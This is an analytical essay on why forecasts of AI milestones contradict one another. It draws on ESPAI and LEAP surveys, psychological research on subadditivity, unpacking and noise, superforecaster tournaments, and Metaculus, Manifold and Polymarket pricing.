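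People who forecast too low a score before the record was set were wrong about the future, but they hadn't overlooked an existing result. For example, a forecast of 15% made on 1 December 2024 could still have come true, though it would have turned out too low. The same forecast made on 10 January 2025 would have been wrong from the start, because the record already stood at 24% and a record can't fall.

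The final result was 40.7%, and according to Epoch AI the median forecast of all respondents was 40%. The median was this close partly because some respondents already knew about o3. The respondents were also not typical of AI researchers. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Although the group expected rapid progress, the forecasts of those who answered early were overtaken within weeks.

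LEAP came close to the same situation in spring 2026, when it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the hours a human expert needs to do it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

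This score exceeded the public's median forecast but not the other two. The experts had expected a rise of 1.9 hours by the end of the year, and 1.6 hours of that came before the survey closed. Their median was still possible, although a forecast made after 8 May should probably have been higher. METR must have had access to the model before publishing its score, so some panelists were predicting a level of ability that already existed, though, as with ChatGPT in 2022, they had no published score to look up.

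People who write surveys can miss published results as well. AI Digest told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 35%, because its staff didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45%. The median forecast was 62% and the final result was 82%. If respondents had expected the same rise of 27 percentage points from the correct starting point, they would have predicted 72%, halving the error. Epoch AI mentions other reasons for the low forecasts, such as a belief that labs would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, so a correct figure might have helped less.

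### Mistakes about the present and contradictions

A person who has never heard of Pluribus can give 2027 for poker without breaking any rule of probability, because they are only mistaken about what AI can already do. A person who knows about Pluribus, thinks that it meets the milestone and still answers 2027 is incoherent. They are certain that the task is feasible now, but they give it less than a 50% chance of being feasible by 2026, and the probability that a milestone has been reached by a given year can't be lower for a later year. Both people give the same answer, so the survey can't be used to distinguish a gap in knowledge from a contradiction. An "already feasible" option would help to separate them.

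Outdated answers are also a different kind of evidence from contradictions. A conflict between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts doesn't show which date is wrong, but the poker answer does if Pluribus counts as reaching the milestone. Deciding whether it counts takes judgement, and the essay shows that careful judges can disagree.

The outdated answers suggest that many respondents forecast without first checking what AI can already do. They may instead choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds. Alexander compares this with Platt's law, the joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had forecast entirely in this way, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

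The habit of placing milestones years ahead can produce good forecasts by luck. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to write a good history essay by 2023, which was about right. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched, the median forecast was 2025, which was less accurate despite six more years of evidence.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 still had some idea of which tasks AI would do first. Levermore scored their answers with the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The answers scored 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time and 0.31 for shuffling the dates among the tasks at random. This seems less true of the 2022 answers. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to do the tasks and the order in which it did them, but that figure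 comes from the first few months after the survey, when few tasks had had time to happen.

The researchers erred in both directions. They were too pessimistic about poker and factual questions but too optimistic about Angry Birds, and Alexander counts six of the 2016 forecasts as too early and six as too late. An outdated picture of the present also matters less for distant milestones, since being five years behind the news affects a forecast for next year much more than one for 2116. The more serious worry is that people who choose a number of years by how hard something sounds have even less evidence to guide them on HLMI and FAOL, where they can't check their guesses against any existing system.

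## Psychological explanations: unpacking, subadditivity and noise

People who date a milestone by how hard it sounds can give different dates for the same event when it is described differently. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s in students, doctors, car mechanics and professional forecasters. Several of their theories might explain why AI researchers expect full automation of labor (FAOL) so much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Nobody seems to have tested these theories on a survey of AI timelines, so applying them to ESPAI is guesswork.

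### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out the best-known of these theories in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The evidence may be solid, such as a homicide rate, or only an impression, such as how much a student resembles a typical engineer. If exactly one of two descriptions A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

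P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s stands for support. Equal support gives 50%, and three times as much support for A as for B gives 75%.

Unpacking an event means listing its parts, as when "homicide" becomes "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but people usually find more support for the longer one. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, suggest that a list may remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, or make them pay more attention to those they had already considered. An event therefore seems more likely when it is unpacked, and less likely when the alternative is unpacked.

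The original theory assumed that a phrase listing the parts gets all the support that the parts would get separately. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky dropped this assumption in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997). In their version,

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger).

Subadditivity is the tendency to judge a whole less probable than the sum of its separately judged parts. It can make people's probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to more than 100%. Koehler and colleagues demonstrated this with 115 people at Stanford, who knew that a student had taken a particular course and was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The participants judged the chance of each major in separate questions, which were scattered through the questionnaire and used different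 students' names. For all but 7 people, the four chances added up to more than 100%. Someone judging "psychology" apparently compares it with "not psychology" and doesn't think hard about the other three majors.

The totals were higher when the student had taken statistics or Western civilization, which suit most social scientists, than when the student had taken French literature or physics. A course that suits all four majors makes each one seem more likely, although the four can't all become more probable at once.

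### Causes missing from a list

An older experiment shows how much a list can affect estimates. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their 1978 study of fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by such a failure were due to each cause. The full tree had six named causes plus "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with only three of these causes, so their estimate for "all other problems" should have included the shares of the missing three.

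| Group | Causes named in the shorter tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22% | 44% |

The last column comes from similar people who saw the full tree. Among them, students gave "all other problems" 8% and mechanics gave it 6%. The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics who saw the shorter tree raised the figure for "all other problems" by about 41% of the amount they should have, compared with 16% and 28% for the two groups of students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports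 that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

AI researchers might therefore be less susceptible than the public when they judge AI research, but they have no such advantage in judging what makes a surgeon's job hard to automate.

In another of the fault-tree experiments, people who saw a shorter tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This is closer to ESPAI, where people judge a whole after thinking about some of its parts. Similarly, among 32 men with experience planning searches for missing people, those who first considered five ways a missing person could have left the search area later thought it more likely that the person was outside it.

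### Details that make an event seem more likely

Adding a detail to a description can also raise its judged probability, even though it makes the event less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), 142 students considered a description of Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned about discrimination. Of these students, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

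Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about world events. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination. The forecasters also gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

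In both the forecasting experiment and ESPAI, separate groups judged two events, one of which entails the other. The experiment shows that experts can judge an event more likely than something it entails, but it doesn't show whether HLMI or FAOL should seem more likely. Mentioning an invasion of Poland made a break in relations easier to believe by supplying a reason for it, but neither the HLMI nor the FAOL question describes how its milestone would come about.

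People do much better when the connection between two events is obvious. None of 96 students thought a runner more likely to finish a mile in under 4 minutes than in under 4 minutes 6 seconds. But 76% thought a sub-4-minute mile with a fast second half more likely than one of those two achievements. Training also helps somewhat. Only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements. AI researchers probably have enough mathematical training to benefit in the same way, but ESPAI never shows them the HLMI and FAOL questions together.

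Another possible mechanism is that people average the likelihoods of a combined event's parts. Carlson and Yates (1989) found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* that people often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two events alone, which averaging would explain. Averaging can't explain all the conjunction results, because 48% of the students judged the fast mile with a fast second half more likely than either part. It doesn't fit FAOL well either. If respondents averaged the dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, FAOL would fall among those dates, but the aggregate forecast puts it decades after all four.

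Philip Tetlock found subadditivity in political experts' forecasts (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). He asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan. As they considered more ways events could unfold, they raised the probabilities of individual outcomes until the total exceeded 100%. The effect was stronger among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, even though foxes forecast better in his other tests. This seems to be because foxes could imagine something plausible in every scenario. If AI researchers behave similarly, asking them to think harder about each obstacle to automation wouldn't necessarily make their forecasts more coherent.

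### Unpacking "not everything is automated yet"

At any given date, either every occupation will be automatable or at least one won't be. The FAOL group first answered questions about particular jobs, and those questions may have unpacked the second possibility.

Suppose a respondent considers whether all jobs will be automatable by 2070, and "yes" and "not yet" each have a support of 4. The judged chance of full automation is 4/(4 + 4), or 50%. Now suppose the earlier questions bring to mind three obstacles, each with a support of 3. If their support adds up, "not yet" has a support of 9, and the judged chance falls to 4/(4 + 9), or 31%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI. In Rottenstreich and Tversky's version, the support for "not yet" could be anywhere from 4 to 9, so the judged chance would lie between 31% and 50%.

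The average answers in the fixed-years framing show how strong the effect would have to be. In support theory, the odds of an event (its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen) equal the support for it divided by the support for the alternative. The odds of HLMI were between three and a half and four times the odds of FAOL:

| Period | Average chance of HLMI | Average chance of FAOL | Odds of HLMI divided by odds of FAOL |
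|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% | 3.5 |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% | 3.8 |
| 40 years for HLMI, 50 for FAOL | 55% | 25% | 3.7 |

For unpacking to explain the whole gap, support for "not yet" would have to be nearly four times as strong in the FAOL group. The fault-tree experiments did produce effects this large. When three causes were merged into "all other problems", the odds people gave that set of causes fell by a factor of more than 5 among students and nearly 3 among mechanics. The effect in ESPAI might well be weaker, because the occupations appeared in earlier questions and not in the FAOL question itself.

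The ratio is steady across the three periods, which is what we would expect if the occupation questions multiplied the support for "not yet" by the same amount each time. But anything else that made people doubt FAOL in the same proportion at every date would produce the same pattern. The odds also come from average answers, and individuals may have behaved differently.

Unpacking a category can also lower its judged probability, the opposite of the expected effect. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples of a category had no effect, while listing unusual ones lowered the judged probability. For example, students gave a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". People who hear "natural cause" probably think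 of heart disease and cancer, and a list of rarer causes draws their attention away from those common causes.

ESPAI's list mixes jobs that seem easy to automate with hard ones, so some may raise the estimate and others may lower it. Support theory in its usual form can't account for Sloman and colleagues' results, so it isn't a reliable basis for predicting the list's combined effect.

The arithmetic also assumes that the support for one possibility doesn't depend on which alternative people compare it with. *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* reports that people's judgments of a cyclist's chance of winning a simulated race systematically violated this assumption. Similarly, thinking about surgeons might change the support for full automation as well as for "not yet".

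Support theory doesn't obviously explain why ESPAI's forecasts put HLMI 17 years away under one framing and 34 years away under the other, because neither framing lists more obstacles.

### Starting from equal chances

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offer another explanation in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal chance and then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how many possibilities the question seems to contain, a bias called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found this bias in five studies, for both separate events and continuous quantities. Knowledge of the subject reduced it, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

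Small changes in wording can shift people's probability estimates. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) compared different ways of asking whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the week. The question seems to have two possible answers when it asks whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, but seven when it asks which day will be hottest. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication, mostly confirmed the 2003 results, but with weaker effects and no consistent support in some scenarios.

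A simple version of the idea, similar to the model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, is

answer = (1 − λ) × belief + λ / n,

where n is the number of possibilities and λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to equal chances. Someone who believes an event is 40% likely and has a λ of one half would answer 45% if they saw two possibilities, but only 28% if they saw six.

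Partition dependence can explain part of the fault-tree results. The causes that the shorter tree grouped under "all other problems" made up four of the seven categories in the full tree, so an equal division would give them 57%. In the shorter tree they made up one of four, or 25%. Under the formula, their estimated share could therefore fall by at most 32 percentage points, even if people ignored everything they knew about cars. The mechanics' figure fell by 23 points, but the students' figures fell by 33 and 38, so the students probably also forgot some of the missing causes.

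In ESPAI, the HLMI and FAOL questions both ask whether something will have happened by a certain date. If respondents see two possibilities each time (it happens or it doesn't), partition dependence pulls both answers towards 50%, so it can't make the FAOL forecasts later than the HLMI ones. It could do that only if the questions about particular jobs made respondents think of full automation as one of many possible outcomes.

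Partition dependence also fails to explain the framing effect. The fixed-years question about HLMI mentions 10, 20 and 40 years, which divide the future into four periods. Equal chances for each would give cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, all higher than the actual averages of 18%, 35% and 55%. A pull towards equal chances would therefore have led to earlier dates in this framing, but the dates are later.

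Partition dependence fits ESPAI's questions about extinction better. In one question, respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, so an equal split gives the worst outcome 20%. In others, they estimate only the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, so an equal split between yes and no gives 50%. Partition dependence predicts lower answers to the five-way question, and fewer respondents did give the worst outcome at least 10% there. However, the differences are small, and the questions describe slightly different events.

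### Answering an easier question

Respondents may also replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick named this "attribute substitution" in 2002. Tversky and Kahneman had already argued in 1983 that people judge probability using impressions they form automatically, such as resemblance and how easily examples come to mind.

To test this, they had one group rank statements about Linda by how closely she resembled a typical member of each class, and had others rank the statements by probability. The average rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. In five medical problems, one group of doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, and another ranked them by how typical they were of the patient's condition. The correlations were above 0.95. In direct comparisons, the doctors ranked a combination of symptoms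 above the less likely symptom in it 91% of the time.

An AI researcher asked about HLMI might instead answer "How impressive is recent progress in AI?", and one asked about FAOL might answer "How easily can I picture a world that doesn't need workers?" The second question would probably lead to a later date. Substitution could also explain why respondents gave late dates for tasks that AI had already done, and why the date for human-level AI hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues asked about 90% of tasks instead of all of them. People who answer from a general impression won't take much notice of a percentage in the definition.

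Substitution is hard to test because someone can nearly always think of an easier question that fits the answers. It might even explain the framing effect, if a question about years brings recent progress to mind and a question about chances brings doubts, but there is no independent evidence that this happens. A fair test would have one group rate how difficult or strange each milestone sounds, without giving dates, and then check how well the ratings predict another group's dates. The most informative milestones would be those whose forecast dates were badly wrong, such as winning at poker, because their apparent difficulty differed from their real difficulty.

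### Random errors around coherent beliefs

The other explanations assume that people's judgements change systematically with the wording. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argue in *Surprisingly Rational* (2014) that many apparent biases come from random error in an otherwise sound process. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting those in which the event happened. Each time they check an example, there is a small chance d of misreading it, so that they count an event that didn't happen or miss one that did. On average their answer is

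(1 − 2d) × belief + d.

If d is 10%, a belief of 5% produces an average answer of 14%, and a belief of 95% produces 86%. A belief of 50% still produces an average answer of 50%, because the errors in each direction cancel.

These random errors also produce subadditivity. Suppose someone believes that two events are 20% and 30% likely and can't both happen. With the same d, their average answers are 26% and 34%, which add up to 60%, but their average answer for "one or the other" is 50%. Random errors can also produce the conjunction fallacy. If a combination of events is nearly as likely as one of its parts, an error can easily reverse their order. But if errors are equally likely for both, the order shouldn't reverse more than about half the time, so the simplest version of the model doesn't easily explain why 85% made the mistake about Linda. Costello and Watts allow somewhat larger errors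 for combined events.

The best evidence for their account comes from sums in which the errors should cancel. For any two events, the rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

The model adds d twice and subtracts it twice, so d cancels out and people's average answers should obey this rule even if they break others. Costello and Watts asked students about pairs of weather events and found that the average was close to zero, although many of the same students committed the conjunction fallacy.

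Koehler and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. With four possible majors, the average total should be 100% plus twice d, whatever course the student had taken. But the total depended on the course, so the error rate would have to be higher for statistics than for physics, and there is no obvious reason why it would be.

Random error can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL either, as long as the people in each group have similar error rates. Errors pull answers towards 50% but never past it, so a group's average belief must be on the same side of 50% as its average answer, and at least as far from it. For the longest periods, respondents' average beliefs must have been at least 55% for HLMI and at most 25% for FAOL, which is still the wrong order if HLMI entails FAOL. Random error in probabilities also can't explain the framing effect, because it doesn't move the date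 at which a person reaches 50%.

Noise is more likely to reverse the order of two answers when coherent answers would be close together. In 2016, for example, the median respondent expected FAOL in 90 years but the automation of one of the last occupations in 100. If most people had nearly the same date in mind for both, small errors would often put FAOL first. Noise may also inflate estimates of very unlikely events. With a d of 5%, people who were certain that AI would not cause human extinction would still put the chance at 5% on average.

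### Data that would separate the explanations

A few changes to ESPAI, each given to a random half of respondents, would help to show which explanation is right:

| Change | Support theory | Partition dependence | Substitution | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about FAOL without the occupation questions | Earlier FAOL date, if the list drew attention to obstacles | Earlier, if the list made respondents think of more outcomes | Little change | No change |
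| Ask about hard jobs before FAOL, instead of the same number of easy ones | Later date after hard jobs | No difference | Later only if FAOL itself sounds harder | No difference |
| Offer 20, 40 and 80 years instead of 10, 20 and 40 | No clear change | Later dates | No clear change | No change in the 50% date |
| Ask the same people again and average their answers | Most contradictions remain | Most remain | Most remain | Random reversals become rarer |

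Leaving out the occupation questions would be especially informative. If the gap stayed at about 70 years, unpacking by those questions could not be its main cause. A smaller gap would be evidence for unpacking or partition dependence, and the lists of hard and easy jobs could then help distinguish them. If respondents gave a later date after seeing the hard jobs, that wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because they might have remembered a real obstacle.

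A yes-or-no question can't distinguish partition dependence from noise. With two possibilities, the two formulas are identical if λ is twice d, so they predict the same average answers. Their predictions differ when the survey changes the number of possibilities and asks people to divide 100% among them, because partition dependence predicts a pull towards an equal share, which changes with the number of possibilities.

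The answers that the organisers discarded may already contain some evidence. If random error led respondents to give lower probabilities for later years, most of the drops should be small, such as from 52% to 50%. If respondents misread the dates as separate periods, many of the drops would be large, and the three probabilities would often add up to 100%.

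## The same tests applied to superforecasters, forecasting platforms and markets

Students, mechanics and professional analysts all made the mistakes psychologists looked for, so AI researchers may be no less coherent than other forecasters. Superforecasters are a natural comparison because they have the best records in earlier tournaments. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets are also useful comparisons because people there can revise their answers and sometimes profit from other people's contradictions.

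### Three months or six

The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in tournaments that began in 2011, and it named the best of them superforecasters. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who helped lead the project with Philip Tetlock, tested whether forecasters take account of how much time a question covers. Daniel Kahneman expected them to ignore the length of time, as people in earlier research had ignored whether 2,000 or 200,000 migratory birds were at risk.

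One group estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months, and another estimated the chance that it would fall within six.

| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Implied chance in the second three months, if it survived the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 11% |

Both pairs of answers obey the rules of probability, because both rise with time. But the regular forecasters' answers imply that the danger to Assad would almost disappear after three months, which is hard to justify. If the danger had stayed constant, a 15% chance over three months would have meant 28% over six, close to the superforecasters' 24%, and a 40% chance would have meant 64%. The test therefore detects answers that are coherent but depend too little on the length of time in the question.

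The superforecasters were also more accurate, since Assad stayed in power until December 2024. On the six-month question, an answer of 24% gets a Brier score of 0.06 (lower is better) and an answer of 41% gets 0.17. If the government had fallen within weeks, the superforecasters would have scored worse, but their two answers would have been just as consistent with each other.

### The tournament of 2022

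Superforecasters answered questions about AI directly in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament ran for four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the longest-range forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer.

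The tournament's median forecasts are higher for later dates, as they should be. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100.

A follow-up survey without rewards or teamwork produced clear contradictions. One question was about "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as any scenario in which the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. Another was about growth of more than 15% in any year by 2100. Both describe the same event, so the figure for 2100 can't be lower, but in all three groups it was:

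| Group | People | Median chance by 2070 | Median chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 78 | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 58 | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 23 | 15% | 5% |

The two questions have matching numbers of respondents, so the same people probably answered both. If they did, at least one person in each group contradicted themselves, because if everyone's answers had been in a consistent order, the medians would have been too. The label "transformative AI" may have caused this. People who read it probably thought about AI, while people who read about 15% growth may have remembered that the world economy has never grown nearly that fast.

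The survey also included the statement "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", which covers the period to the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed with it, but only 26% gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070. Among experts, the shares were 61% and 36%. If agreeing means thinking something at least 50% likely, at least 12% of superforecasters and 25% of experts gave conflicting answers, except for any whose probability of AGI first reached 50% in 2071 or 2072. Some may have used "agree" more loosely, to mean that AGI was a serious possibility.

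Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views "appear inconsistent". On the growth questions, the superforecasters' medians conflict much less than the experts'. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

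### LEAP's dates for AGI and eight-hour tasks

In April and May 2026, LEAP put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote in the institute's summary sets a different standard, "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks".)

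Panelists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this if it happened. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These years assume that AGI eventually arrives, so they are earlier than the years when the overall chance reaches 50%. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives at all, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's answers.

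The same survey asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median year was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. AGI under LEAP's definition almost entails this milestone, because it has to outperform very good programmers at most of their work, though the longest tasks might fall in the 10% that the definition leaves out. Experts and superforecasters both put the software milestone about 20 years before AGI, which is the right order but unsurprising given such a large gap.

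The groups' forecasts for the end of 2026, which started from a record of 1.5 hours, allow a harder test, similar to the one about Assad. Together with the eight-hour dates, they imply how often the record would have to double:

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Doubling time until end of 2026 | Doubling time after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 39 months |
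| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 93 months |

All three pairs of forecasts are coherent, but they all imply that progress slows sharply as soon as 2026 ends. The superforecasters' answers imply the mildest slowdown. Some panelists may have expected progress to slow then. Others may have answered each question separately, using recent results for the near date and a general impression for the distant one.

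An earlier LEAP forecast was coherent but wrong. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The predictions were consistent with each other because the later one was higher, but AI reached 33% about five years early.

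### Overlapping questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time. It has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI. To count as general, a system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. It also needs robotic skills and high scores in tests of knowledge and programming, according to Longterm Wiki. The criteria for weakly general AI are easier. A third question asks how many months after weakly general AI a superintelligent AI will follow.

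The table compares the October 2025 median dates on the page for Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, with those Metaculus showed in October 2026. Each superintelligence date is the median date for weakly general AI plus the median wait, which was 32.8 months in 2025 and 28.1 months in 2026.

| Milestone | Date in October 2025 | Date in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
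| Weakly general AI | October 2027 | September 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI | July 2030 | January 2030 |
| General AI | June 2033 | November 2030 |

The forecasts place weakly general AI before general AI, as they should. They also seem to place superintelligence before general AI, by ten months in the latest figures and almost three years in the earlier ones. That looks incoherent, because a superintelligent system should be able to do everything the general AI question requires.

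But medians don't add this way. Suppose each of two independent steps is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 years. The median for each step is 2 years, but the median for both together is 13, because in five of the nine combinations at least one step takes 12 years. Metaculus's forecasts have similarly long tails, and the middle half of the forecast for the wait runs from 8 to 117 months. The published figures don't show whether the contradiction is real, because that depends on how the two waits are related. If they are independent, smooth curves through the published ranges put the median for superintelligence in about 2032, after general AI. If a late first step usually means a slow second one, the median would be closer to January 2030 and the contradiction could be real.

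The questions also attract different people. By October 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when general AI would arrive, but only 357 had forecast the wait for superintelligence. Forecasts can also change quickly. In June 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028, nine months later than the October median.

A quarter of the probability in the latest forecast for weakly general AI fell before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system qualified but that nobody had tested it yet. Others may not have updated their answers.

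Two other pairs of forecasts are in the right order. In October 2025, forecasters expected AI to pass a long adversarial Turing test in May 2029, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). That is four years before they expected general AI, which requires passing a similar test. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) shows that they also expected a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions, about ten months before superintelligent AI in general.

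Forecasts on Manifold, where people bet play money, put passing the Turing test later than the general AI that requires it. In April 2026, *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave an expected year of 2036 for general AI under Metaculus's criteria. In May, *AGI When?* gave an expected year of 2046 for passing a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Both figures are averages, and if one event can't come after another, its average date can't be later either, so the long-tail argument can't explain the reversal. The Turing test market may have implied a stricter test, but the number of traders probably matters more, since that market had about 1,100 and the general AI market had only 23.

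### How a trader profits from incoherent prices

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 35 cents suggests a probability of about 35%. Suppose a market priced full automation of labor (FAOL) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at the average chances that ESPAI respondents gave for the next 20 years, about 12% and 35%. A trader could buy "yes" on FAOL for 12 cents and "no" on HLMI for 65 cents, a total of 77 cents. If HLMI entails FAOL, only three outcomes are possible:

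| Within 20 years | "Yes" on FAOL pays | "No" on HLMI pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arrives | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Only FAOL arrives | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Both arrive | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The trader makes at least 23 cents whatever happens, without knowing anything about AI. Economists call this guaranteed profit arbitrage. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes it for logically related markets on the prediction site Polymarket, such as one on who wins a state election and another on the winning margin. As traders buy the two contracts, they push the price of FAOL up and the price of HLMI down until the profit disappears. If the contracts' wording allowed HLMI to arrive without FAOL, the profit would no longer be guaranteed, and the trader could lose all 77 cents.

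The 20-year wait would deter most traders. Turning 77 cents into $1 over 20 years is a return of 1.3% a year. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere would pay no more than 46 cents for a certain dollar in 20 years. The two prices could therefore be in the wrong order by up to 54 cents before it was worth trading to correct them.

This happens over much shorter periods too. For months in 2025, traders could pay about 96 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. Gebele and Matthes (2026) argue in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that such prices reflect the cost of locking up money as well as beliefs. Near-certain contracts tended to be cheaper the longer they had to run, but this effect shrank by 48% to 88% when they adjusted for that cost. Polymarket now pays 4% a year on some long-dated positions, which reduces the cost of waiting.

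The delay also affects which contradictions traders remove. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) examines Polymarket events in which exactly one of several outcomes can happen. If "yes" contracts on every outcome cost 95 cents in total, a trader can buy them all but must wait for the result to collect $1. If the "no" contracts are too cheap, Polymarket lets the trader convert them into cash and other contracts immediately. In order-book data from April and May 2026, the researchers found 2,098 periods in which the "yes" side offered a profit after fees and 36 in which the "no" side did. They estimate that traders made $1.09 million from immediate conversion and $32,000 from complete sets they had to hold until the result.

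Competition has reduced the median profit per conversion from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026. Even a small extra fee would therefore make many contradictions unprofitable to correct.

In very small markets, almost nobody is looking for a profit. About 20 people had traded in Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, which gave "before 2025" a 1.3% chance and "before 2026" only 1.2%, although the second period includes the first. The chances of "before 2030" and "after 2030 / never" added up to 104%. Buying "no" on both would have cost 96 units of play money and returned 100.

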